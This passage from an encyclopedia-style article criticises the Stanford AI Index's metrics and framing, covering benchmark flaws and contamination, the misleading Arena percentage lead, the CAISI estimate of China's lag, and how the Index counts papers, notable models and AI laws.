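# Criticisms of the Stanford AI Index's metrics and framing

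## What the AI Index is and the case its makers give for it

The AI Index is an annual report on artificial intelligence published by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It gathers data on how many papers researchers publish, how well models do on tests, how much money investors put into AI companies, what laws governments pass and what the public thinks. The first edition came out in 2017 and the ninth on 13 April 2026. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) counts nine chapters and 423 pages in the ninth edition. Few people read all of that, and most press coverage repeats the top takeaways, the short numbered findings at the front, of which the 2026 edition has fifteen.

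The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, at Stanford, which was endowed by Eric Horvitz, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, and his wife Mary. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, describe AI100 as a periodic assessment of the field meant to run for a century. It began in December 2014 and issued its first report in September 2016. Its faculty director, Russ Altman, wanted something more continuous alongside those reviews, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017). Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived the index and recruited a committee of Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Jack Clark,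 then at OpenAI. Stanford compared the index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500 stock index. Shoham justified it more modestly, saying that people discussing AI were "flying blind" because they lacked the data to judge how much was going on.

### How the report is made

A steering committee of 18 oversees the 2026 edition. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California chairs it, with Perrault as co-chair. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists only seven staff and researchers under them, two of them students, so most of the data has to come from outside. Epoch AI, a research group, supplies data on AI models, and the analytics company Quid supplies data on investment. LinkedIn provides figures from its members' profiles, and Lightcast, a labour-market data company, provides figures from job advertisements. The Index relies on a survey by the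 consultancy McKinsey for data on the use of AI inside companies, which 1,993 people in 105 countries answered in the summer of 2025.

These suppliers also make some of the decisions about what counts as AI. The appendix credits employees of Quid, Lightcast and LinkedIn with preparing the material under their companies' names. Lightcast, for example, treats a job posting as an AI job if the text mentions any one of more than 300 skills listed in the appendix, including "Servomotor" and "Sorting Algorithm". This observation does not come from a named critic, but any reader can check it. It does not show that the job figures are badly wrong, since few postings may match on those terms alone, but it illustrates how much the figures can depend on a supplier's definition.

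The chapter on technical performance depends on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. One benchmark, OSWorld, consists of ordinary computer tasks, and the best score on it rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% within about a year.

### From a dataset to a headline

Several groups handle a figure before a newspaper reports it. For one figure in the 2026 edition, the data supplier Zeki identifies AI researchers and developers outside China by their visible output, such as papers and models. The Index's staff use Zeki's data to calculate each country's net flow, which is the number of these people who move in minus the number who move out. For the United States, net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on a chart of 12-month rolling averages.

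The wording changes in the chapter highlights on Stanford HAI's web page *Research and Development*, which report that the number of researchers and developers "moving to the United States" has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Top takeaway 7 repeats this. But the section on mobility measures only net flow, so the 89% presumably describes net flow too, not arrivals. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave in one year, net flow is 300. If 1,000 arrive and 970 leave the next year, net flow falls 90% to 30, even though the same number of people moved to the country. This, again, is an observation rather than a published criticism. The net-flow chart and its explanation are in section 1.8 of the report.

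On the day of publication, HAI's own article for general readers, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), put the claim about scholars moving to the United States under the heading "America's Draw Fades". Fortune (2026) repeated the claim three days later but added that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving. The Next Web (2026) later reported that 80% *of the decline* had happened in the last year, whereas the original claim was that the number had fallen by 80% in that year. If the number stood at 100 in 2017 and 11 in 2025, an 80% fall in the last year means it stood at 55 the year before. The last year then accounts for 44 of the 89 points lost, or about half.

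Not all of these changes are the makers' fault. The one from net flow to "moving to" is, because it happened inside the report.

### The makers' case

The makers' main case for the AI Index is its continuity. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) places long-term tracking "at the heart of our mission", and such tracking shows changes that a single year's figures would miss. For example, Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives the share of new North American AI PhDs who went into industry as 44.4% in 2010 and 65.7% in 2019, which looked like a steady drain on universities. According to the 2026 edition, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates took jobs in academia.

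The makers also publish the raw data behind the charts in a public folder, and the appendix details the search terms, survey dates and definitions. The complaint about servomotors is possible only because Lightcast's list is public. However, some suppliers don't share their underlying records. LinkedIn, for example, provides only aggregates, so outsiders can redo the calculations but can't inspect the profiles.

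Another argument for the Index is its neutrality. The 2026 introduction points out that much of the data on AI comes from organisations with a stake in its success, which makes a neutral source more valuable. This is a strong argument, because an AI company that reports its own test results has good reason to choose flattering ones. Gil and Perrault write in their joint message that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. Without something like the Index, a legislator who wanted a single overview of models, money, jobs and law would have to assemble it from company announcements, consultants' surveys and scattered academic papers.

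Stanford HAI calls the 2026 edition the most comprehensive one available, but says in the next sentence that it "remains incomplete" and that what nobody can yet measure matters as much as what people can. Gil and Perrault also write that the tools for evaluating models "are struggling to stay relevant". As early as 2017, Shoham said that the first edition was too centred on the United States. However, only some caveats appear in the top takeaways. Takeaway 7 includes the caveat that private investment probably understates China's spending, but it gives the 89% figure without mentioning net flow.

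### The 2019 workshop on measurement

The people behind the Index examined these problems in public long before the ninth edition. On 30 October 2019 they brought more than 150 people to Stanford for a day of presentations on how to measure AI. The guests came from companies such as Google, Apple and LinkedIn, from the International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization and the European Commission, and from advocacy groups including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports on the more than 40 presentations.

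The write-up lists six central problems. The first is how to define AI, since every count of papers, companies or jobs depends on the definition. The others are how to use publication data and how to measure technical progress, economic effects (especially on jobs), effects on society, and the risks of systems already in use.

Several speakers criticized the kinds of numbers the Index publishes. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, argued that "human-level performance" on language tasks means only a certain score on a narrow benchmark. He proposed adversarial evaluation, which uses tests that are trivial for people but hard for machines. A person who reads "Father Chrostmas is also known as" ignores the misspelling and answers "Santa Claus", while a language model of that time might well fail. Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure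 stops being a good one once people make it a target. She wanted qualitative information alongside citation counts, which are a proxy for a paper's influence, and benchmark scores, which are a proxy for usefulness. Michael Page, of a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, warned that comparing government spending between countries can mislead because the spending serves different functions in each.

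Daria Mehra of Quid, which provides the Index's investment data, told the workshop that some companies produce AI, some apply it, and some are "just posers" that write AI into their descriptions. She recommended checking filings, patents, news and other sources to tell them apart. Quid's method in the 2026 appendix still begins by searching company descriptions and websites for phrases such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning".

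At least one proposal did get into the report. Lars Kotthoff of the University of Wyoming objected that contests between algorithms give all the credit to the overall winner, even when a losing program is the best on some part of the problem. He suggested the Shapley value, a tool from game theory that measures how much a program improves a group's performance when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the programs could join. A second version credits a program only from the date it existed, so that early work is fairly recognized. The 2021 edition applied new measures of this kind to two fields, automated theorem proving and the satisfiability of logical formulas.

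The Index's makers knew about many of the difficulties by 2020, when they put them in writing. This makes them harder to excuse where a later edition presents a figure without the qualification their own workshop supplied.

### How independent the Index is

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page promises "unbiased, rigorously vetted" data and describes the project as an independent initiative. It is independent in the sense that a university institute publishes it and no AI company owns it. But companies are represented on its committee, supply its data and help pay for it. Most of the evidence for this is in the makers' own documents.

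Five of the 18 committee members in 2026 are listed with a company: Jack Clark (Anthropic, which he co-founded), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase) and Shoham (AI21 Labs). The same five appear with the same companies in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025). HAI states that it relies on philanthropy, but Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news company Toutiao helped to fund the first edition, and Mishra and colleagues thank McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, Genpact, AI21 Labs and PwC as sponsors. For 2026, a third-party guide, Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* (2026), lists Google, OpenAI, Quid and Infosys among the funders, along with the US National Science Foundation and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Suppliers also get publicity from the arrangement. Quid's download page, *2025 AI Index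 Report* (2025), advertises the report as "Developed in partnership with QUID".

These are real conflicts of interest. Top takeaway 2 of the 2026 edition puts an Anthropic model 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sits on the committee. But this doesn't prove any effect on the report, and some of the evidence points against one. The 2026 edition names the contributors to each chapter, and Clark is not among them, though Niebles and Shoham contributed to the chapter on technical performance. The makers have also published unwelcome material. The 2021 edition lists Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru among the five AI ethics stories that drew the most attention in 2020, when Google was a sponsor. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which is in a separate file, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among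 the companies that no longer disclose how they trained some of their largest models. Showing that a company had altered a finding would require drafts, correspondence or an account from someone who worked on the report, because lists of names cannot settle the question either way.

The makers have documented another kind of influence, which is that the Index's coverage depends on what its suppliers can provide. AI Index (2018) admits that the first edition was "heavily skewed" towards North America and attributes this to the project having few partners elsewhere. That skew arose without any outside pressure. The 2026 edition has similar gaps. Zeki's talent data leaves out China and LinkedIn's sample of countries omits mainland China, although the report's second takeaway compares China with the United States. This dependence on suppliers seems a better-founded worry than a company quietly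 editing a chapter, and it affects more of the figures.

Critics make four main objections to the Index's measures and framing. The first is that benchmark scores are poor proxies for what AI models can do. The second, which Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith have pressed, is that counts of papers, models, laws and dollars do not measure what readers think they measure. The third is that the Index presents AI as a contest between nations. The fourth is that it has little on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm from misuse of AI or loss of human control over it.

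## Benchmark scores as a measure of capability

A benchmark score can mislead in several ways. The test may be saturated, with the leading models all scoring so high that it no longer separates them. The answer key may contain errors. A developer may tune a model to the test, or the questions may have appeared in the model's training data. A model can also do well on exam questions but be little help with real work. Most of the researchers who have documented these problems were writing about the benchmarks, not the AI Index, which takes its scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements. But any flaws in those scores carry over to the Index, and the first two of its top takeaways for 2026 rely on scores with serious flaws.

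### What the makers have conceded

In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the AI Index steering committee acknowledged that most benchmarks had reached a point "where we cannot do much better". The top score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, was 91% in 2021 and rose only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. Her team left some benchmarks out of that year's report because the scores had barely moved. Parli also said that ChatGPT did quite well on some benchmarks but gave wrong answers when people used it.

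Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of that year's edition, has a subsection called "Benchmarking AI". It discusses saturation and also contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data. It repeats the co-chairs' warning about developers' own scores and adds that many benchmarks lack proper documentation or any measure of statistical significance. It also concedes that strong scores do "not always translate to real-world utility".

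On the next page they write that the Index "assumes that company-reported results are accurate", which is hard to reconcile with the warning. The assumption may matter less in practice, because most charts in the chapter cite an outside leaderboard as their source. A staff of seven could hardly rerun the tests. The summary chart comparing models with people is an exception, since it cites only the AI Index.

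### Errors in the questions

On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the top 15 models in early 2026 all scored between 87.0% and 91.2%. When scores are this close, a few bad questions can change the ranking. Question errors are therefore worth reporting, but the figures in the AI Index are probably wrong. Its "invalid question rates" range from 2% on MMLU Math, a set of high-school problems, to 42% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

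The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Truong, Tu and colleagues looked for bad questions by studying the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a test measures a single ability, a model that gets one question right should be more likely to get the others right. A question that strong models tend to miss and weak models tend to get right breaks this pattern. For each of nine benchmarks, the researchers calculated how well every question agreed with the rest, using answers from 40 to 91 models. They then gave the 50 most suspicious questions to human reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical tests. Their measure, Precision@50, is the share of those 50 that the reviewers confirmed as invalid.

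The Index's chart of "Precision@50" shows values of 9%, 23% and 31%, but a score out of 50 questions can only be an even percentage, because each question counts for 2%. The values appear to be counts of questions mislabelled as percentages. If so, reviewers confirmed 42 of the 50 suspicious questions in GSM8K, or 84%, which matches the highest precision that Truong and colleagues report. No published critic seems to have raised this, but anyone can check it by comparing the chart with the paper.

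The 42% and 84% figures come from reviewers who looked only at questions already under suspicion, so they are not error rates for GSM8K as a whole. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of the test that put the share of invalid questions at about 5%, but the labels they took from it mark 88 of 997 questions, or 9%, as invalid. When they checked the first 100 questions themselves, about 30 failed, nearly all because of faults in the automatic marking. In one case, the grader rejected "$7.00" when the right answer was $7. The error rate for GSM8K is therefore anywhere from 5% to 30%, depending on what counts as an error.

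The mistake makes benchmarks look worse than the study does, and the organisation relies on benchmarks, so carelessness is a likelier explanation than bias. The Index's makers could have checked with Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the paper and contributed to the chapter. Stanford HAI's article *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), published four months before the 2026 edition, quotes Truong correctly saying that more than eight in ten of the *flagged* questions had flaws.

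The errors are still a problem. On GSM8K, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second after it.

### The human baseline and SWE-bench Verified

The summary chart at the front of the chapter puts eleven benchmarks on one scale. It shows each year's best model score as a percentage of a human score on the same test, the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score in 2025 was 93% and the human baseline is 81.2%, so the model scored about 115% of the human baseline.

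This scale makes different tests comparable, but it hides how often a model fails. On OSWorld, the best model scores 66.3% and people score roughly 72%, so the model reaches about 92% of the human baseline while failing one task in three. The baseline also represents different things on different tests. The chapter uses the score of expert validators for GPQA Diamond, but the score of the *best* human expert for MMMU, which combines text with pictures and diagrams.

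The AI Index's summary of results on SWE-bench Verified can mislead readers. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each a reported issue that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the issue's description and the code, writes its own fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it cannot see. In the first top takeaway, Stanford HAI describes performance as going from "60% to near 100% of meeting the human baseline in a single year". The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) shortened this to a jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent". A reader would naturally conclude that models now solve almost every problem, but the chapter's own chart shows the leader, Claude 4.5 Opus, at 76.8% in February 2026.

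The Decoder left out the baseline, but the chapter's wording made it easy to miss. One sentence in the chapter gives the rise as "approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025" without stating that these are percentages of the human baseline. The chapter's section on SWE-bench does not give a human score, so readers have to infer it. If a best score between 77% and 81% is at least 95% of the baseline, the baseline is somewhere between 77% and 85%. This is strangely low, since people had already fixed every issue in the test. It may represent what one programmer can do in limited time, but the section does not explain it.

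A more basic reason to leave SWE-bench Verified out of the first takeaway is that OpenAI, which created the benchmark, had abandoned it seven weeks before the 2026 edition came out. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, one test requires a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions.

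The 59.4% error rate applies only to those 138 problems, which were the hard cases. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the test was close to saturated even though that score looks far from perfect.

OpenAI also found contamination when it had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see how much of the problems they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce details of the original human fix or the problem text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this finding, since an Anthropic model led the public leaderboard, but the evidence counts against OpenAI's own models as well. Epoch AI, which supplies data to the Index, now labels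 the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, though it had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%.

Neither the chapter's section on SWE-bench nor "Benchmarking AI" mentions OpenAI's decision. Seven weeks is short notice for such a long report, but the AI Index team could still have chosen another example for the first takeaway.

### What a lead of 2.7% means

The AI Index's second top takeaway is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by just 2.7%. This percentage compares Arena scores, although the takeaway does not name the measure. The scores come from a website where people type in a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The 39-point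 difference is 2.7% of the lower score.

This percentage has no meaning. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If model A is *d* points ahead of model B, the expected share of votes for A, ignoring ties, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Adding 1,000 points to every model's score, or subtracting 1,000, would change the percentage lead but none of these predictions. With 1,000 points subtracted, the models would have 503 and 464, and the lead would become 8.4% even though neither model's performance had changed. Arena scores have an arbitrary zero point, as Celsius temperatures do, so dividing one score by another is as misleading as calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

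A minor symptom of this problem is that the chapter gives the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as 3.3% in the highlights and 3.4% in the text. Both percentages are correct, because the 49-point gap is 3.3% of the higher score and 3.4% of the lower. Like the point about the chart of question errors, this observation comes from the report's own figures, not from a published criticism.

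With *d* = 39, the formula predicts that users would prefer the American model to the Chinese one about 56% of the time. That is a small lead, so "effectively closed" is a fair description of the gap in Arena voters' preferences. For comparison, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points in May 2023, which corresponds to 73% of votes.

Voters' preferences may not show capability. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models. They found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

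Choosing the highest-rated of several versions inflates scores even when the versions are equally good, because every rating includes some luck. If luck typically shifts a rating by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. That is half of the lead in the second takeaway, if the company can keep that score.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. If they are right,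 Arena probably overstates how good the large American companies' models are, and the true American lead over China on this measure may be even smaller than 39 points.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that leaderboards like Arena measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users. The evidence from Singh and colleagues does not support so strong a claim, since a model can adapt to Arena's users partly by becoming more helpful to them. Stanford HAI takes a middle position in the chapter, warning that preferences "may not align with correctness" and recommending Arena as a complement to other tests. However, the second takeaway uses Arena alone and does not name it. The Decoder also repeats the 2.7% figure without naming Arena, in the same paragraph as a comparison of the two countries' private investment.

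### A government estimate of eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator of AI models, gave a very different answer less than three weeks after the 2026 edition came out. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it judged the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier. The model performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

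Before seeing the results, CAISI chose nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, it used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. A model's estimated ability therefore depends on how many tasks it solves in each benchmark, not which ones.

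On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own technical report, by contrast, puts V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, so faulty settings probably don't explain the disagreement. It comes from the choice of tests, since V4 fell behind mainly on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, such as a non-public set of abstract puzzles (46% against 79% for GPT-5.5) and a set of difficult hacking challenges (32% against 71%).

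CAISI's number has weaknesses too. It gives each of the five fields equal weight, and abstract reasoning rests on a single benchmark. A single number for ability also assumes that models differ along one dimension. Truong and colleagues, whose method starts from the same formula, warn that this assumption may not hold for real benchmarks. In mathematics, for example, there is almost no lag. CAISI is also part of the government of one of the two countries being compared, although fixing the tests in advance limits how far that could influence the result.

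The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and different kinds of work. Arena's figures date from March, before CAISI tested V4. Most people's everyday questions are probably easy enough for both countries' best models to answer well, in which case voters will split almost evenly even if a large gap remains on hard tasks. The second takeaway would be accurate if it said that the gap had nearly closed in users' preferences, but it refers to "performance" in general, and CAISI's results are good evidence against that broader claim.

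### Newer measures and the direction of the error

Some newer tests partly address the objection. CAISI keeps its software test, PortBench, private, which makes contamination much less likely. The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025, measures usefulness more directly by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best score rose from 2.5% initially to 41.3% by November 2026. This test avoids the complaint about exam questions but could still saturate, since another year of similar gains would bring the best score close to the ceiling.

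The research group METR measures time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This scale has no maximum, but METR still has to keep finding longer tasks, and most of its tasks involve software. A 50% success rate is also much lower than an employer would want from a worker.

Saturation by itself makes the AI Index understate progress, because a model already near the maximum score on a test has little room to show improvement. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it, while the Remote Labor Index went on to show very rapid gains. Contamination and selective publication inflate scores. These errors matter little for the first takeaway's broad claim that AI is not plateauing, since there is plenty of better evidence.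 On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year.

Saturation does more harm to comparisons between models, because it makes the models look alike. CAISI tested the same four models on three mathematics contests and PortBench. All four scored at least 90% on the contests, but their PortBench scores ranged from 41% to 78%.

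## Counting papers, models, laws and investment

Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, and Jeffrey Funk, who has written a book on technology bubbles, criticised the AI Index's counts soon after the 2019 edition. In Mind Matters' *Stanford’s AI Index Report* (2020), they called the Index a "well-intentioned hodgepodge" of data related to AI and rejected Stanford's comparison of it with GDP. Mind Matters belongs to a centre committed to "human exceptionalism", which gives it a reason to doubt AI, but Funk and Smith's argument about measurement doesn't depend on that commitment.

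Funk and Smith drew an analogy with the dot-com bubble of 1995–2000, when investors judged internet companies partly by "hits", the number of files that visitors' browsers requested. Companies put dozens of images on each page, because each image counted as a hit. Funk and Smith saw the same problem in two of the Index's highlights. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by more than 300% between 1998 and 2018, and NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, expected 13,500 people in 2019, 41% more than the year before. These numbers measure activity, and would have risen just as much if the extra research had led nowhere.

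The comparison with GDP fails for a related reason. GDP measures goods and services in a single unit, money, so a rise after adjusting for inflation means that an economy has produced more. The Index's figures, such as conference visitors and patents, have no common unit and can't be added together. Funk and Smith wanted to know how AI affected productivity, first in fields where it had already had some success, such as advertising and online shopping, and then in harder ones, such as law and health care. They also asked how fast it was spreading from the easy uses to the hard ones.

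The 2026 edition does much of this. Stanford HAI breaks down companies' use of AI by industry and business function. It also reports studies in which AI helped customer-support agents resolve 14–15% more issues an hour and software developers complete 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to code), and one in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower. Some of these studies still count activity rather than finished products. A developer can produce more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

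Productivity across the US economy grew by 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, one of the sources in the same chapter, estimates that AI currently contributes 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity, a related measure.

GDP also leaves out most of the value of free products, which the 2026 edition tries to estimate for generative AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, a member of the steering committee, and his colleagues asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. Users' answers implied an average value of $125 a month, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The top takeaways include this total. But the median was only $11.40, so most of the total must come from a minority of users who value these tools very highly.

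Funk and Smith's doubts about AI itself have held up less well. They wondered whether companies could keep paying for larger experiments, and quoted Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, who said a single experiment might cost seven figures but would not cost nine or ten because "nobody can afford that". OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, a yearly total that could include several experiments in the range Pesenti ruled out. Funk and Smith also thought driverless cars were still far off, but Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Their figure for US productivity growth, about 0.5% and falling, now looks like a low point.

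### Papers and citations

Stanford HAI counts AI papers by running a program called the CSO Classifier on the titles and abstracts of English-language papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. The program looks for exact matches with a list of 15,000 computer science topics and then for words with similar meanings. It then removes outliers and adds broader categories. Every paper it assigns to AI counts equally, whether it introduces a new kind of model or applies an old method to a small dataset. The total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. About 62,500 of the 2024 papers were in repositories, where researchers can post work before peer review.

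China produced 17.8% of the 2024 papers and the United States 7.3%, but 39.3% have no known country. Stanford HAI thinks a recent jump in this last group probably reflects changes in the catalogue's records. China very likely still leads, because the United States would draw level only if its share of the unidentified papers exceeded China's by about 27 percentage points. The three-point fall that Stanford HAI reports in the American share is less certain, because known countries' shares tend to shrink when more papers lack a country label, even if no country has published less.

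China publishes the most AI papers, but that doesn't show that its research is better. Citation counts partly correct for this, although speakers at the 2019 workshop warned that citations are only a proxy for influence. Chinese papers received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024 and American papers 12.6%, but the average American paper received about 50% more citations than the average Chinese paper.

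Stanford HAI also identifies the 100 most-cited papers of each year. Researchers at American institutions contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while the Chinese figure rose from 33 to 41. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both, and the 2024 list will change as citations accumulate. Still, this rise is better evidence of China's progress than the raw count of papers, because publishing many weak papers would not have produced it.

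Citation counts can't correct for unpublished research. Companies produced 19 of the top 100 papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, while their share of notable models rose to more than 90%. Since the leading companies now disclose less about how they train their models, a count of papers probably misses more of the important work each year.

How countries rank on AI patents depends on the measure used. China accounts for 74.2% of AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%, but American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010. The two figures are only loosely comparable because they cover different periods and because inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

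### Notable models

The Index counts AI models using a list of notable ones that Epoch AI selects by hand, based on criteria such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance and high citation rates. Stanford HAI warns that the list is "not a census of all AI models". A census would arguably be less useful, since people upload hundreds of thousands of models to the website Hugging Face every quarter and most of them matter little. Epoch's list includes 50 models released in 2025 from the United States and 30 from China.

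Counting models gives every model on the list equal weight. OpenAI has 19 entries for 2025 and Anthropic has seven, although an Anthropic model led the Arena ranking in March 2026.

The list also changes after publication, which makes comparisons between years unreliable. The 2025 edition gave the United States 40 notable models for 2024 and China 15. The 2026 edition gives 50 and 30 for 2025 and describes both as declines from 2024. Both can be declines only if Epoch has since raised the 2024 figures above 50 and 30, more than doubling China's.

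According to a footnote, Epoch keeps adding models, but the chapter's overview still presents the drop in notable models from 2024 to 2025 as a finding. One chart shows 98 models for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Adding four more for 2025 and none for 2024 would turn the decline into an increase. No published critic seems to have pointed this out, but the two editions are easy to compare.

### Laws

For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI searched the legislative records of 114 countries, plus Hong Kong and Macao, for the term "artificial intelligence" translated into the local language. A law qualified if the term appeared anywhere in its title or text, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025). Stanford HAI counted each law once, for a total of 204 in 2016–24.

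The 2026 edition covers only the G20 countries and uses data from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes the new procedure. An automated search of legislative websites finds texts containing terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", an AI system analyses them, and people check the results, with each law still counted once.

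For several countries, the new totals are lower than the old ones even though they cover one more year, which could not happen if the counting rule had stayed the same.

| Country | 2016–24, in the 2025 edition | 2016–25, in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

Stanford HAI's list of American AI laws includes the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against sharing intimate images without consent. The new method therefore gives at most 24 US laws for 2016–24, compared with 27 under the old one. Russia's figures differ much more. The 2025 edition ranked it first in the world for 2024, with seven laws that year alone, but the 2026 edition gives it five for the whole decade.

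The new method is probably better, because a human checker can remove laws that mention AI only in passing, and Stanford HAI notes the change. But its makers justify the Index mainly by its continuity, and readers can't use these two editions to tell whether Russia is passing more AI laws or fewer. The new data also leave out Portugal, Belgium and Spain, which were among the six most active countries in the old ranking.

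Even a perfect count of AI laws would be a poor measure of how strictly a country regulates AI. The National Defense Authorization Act, a large American defence law, can contain many separate provisions on AI but counts once, the same as a Belgian decree that set up an advisory committee. The count covers laws but not regulators' rules, so China's total of one leaves out the compulsory labelling rules for AI-generated content that its regulators issued in March 2025. Stanford HAI acknowledges that volume is "not a measure of significance".

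The figures for US states are more consistent over time. State legislatures passed one AI-related law in 2016, 49 in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. The individual states' totals add up to 265 laws for 2016–24 in the older edition and 416 for 2016–25 in the newer one. The difference is 151, one more than the number reported for 2025, so the method doesn't seem to have changed.

The growth is real, but a law only has to contain the phrase "artificial intelligence" in its final text to be counted. As AI becomes a common topic, more laws on other subjects will mention it. One law in the 2024 count provides $1.26 billion for information technology in Massachusetts, of which $25 million is for AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, limits the state's power to restrict the use of computers and AI, but it is counted the same way as a law that adds restrictions.

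To measure stringency, researchers would have to read each law and record whom it binds, what it requires, what the penalties are and when it takes effect. That date can change after a law is signed. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI Act in May 2024, but the state later postponed key duties until mid-2026. Measuring enforcement would require other data, such as regulators' budgets, the investigations they open and the fines they collect. To rank countries, researchers would also have to weight each element, and reasonable people would choose different weights.

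### Private investment

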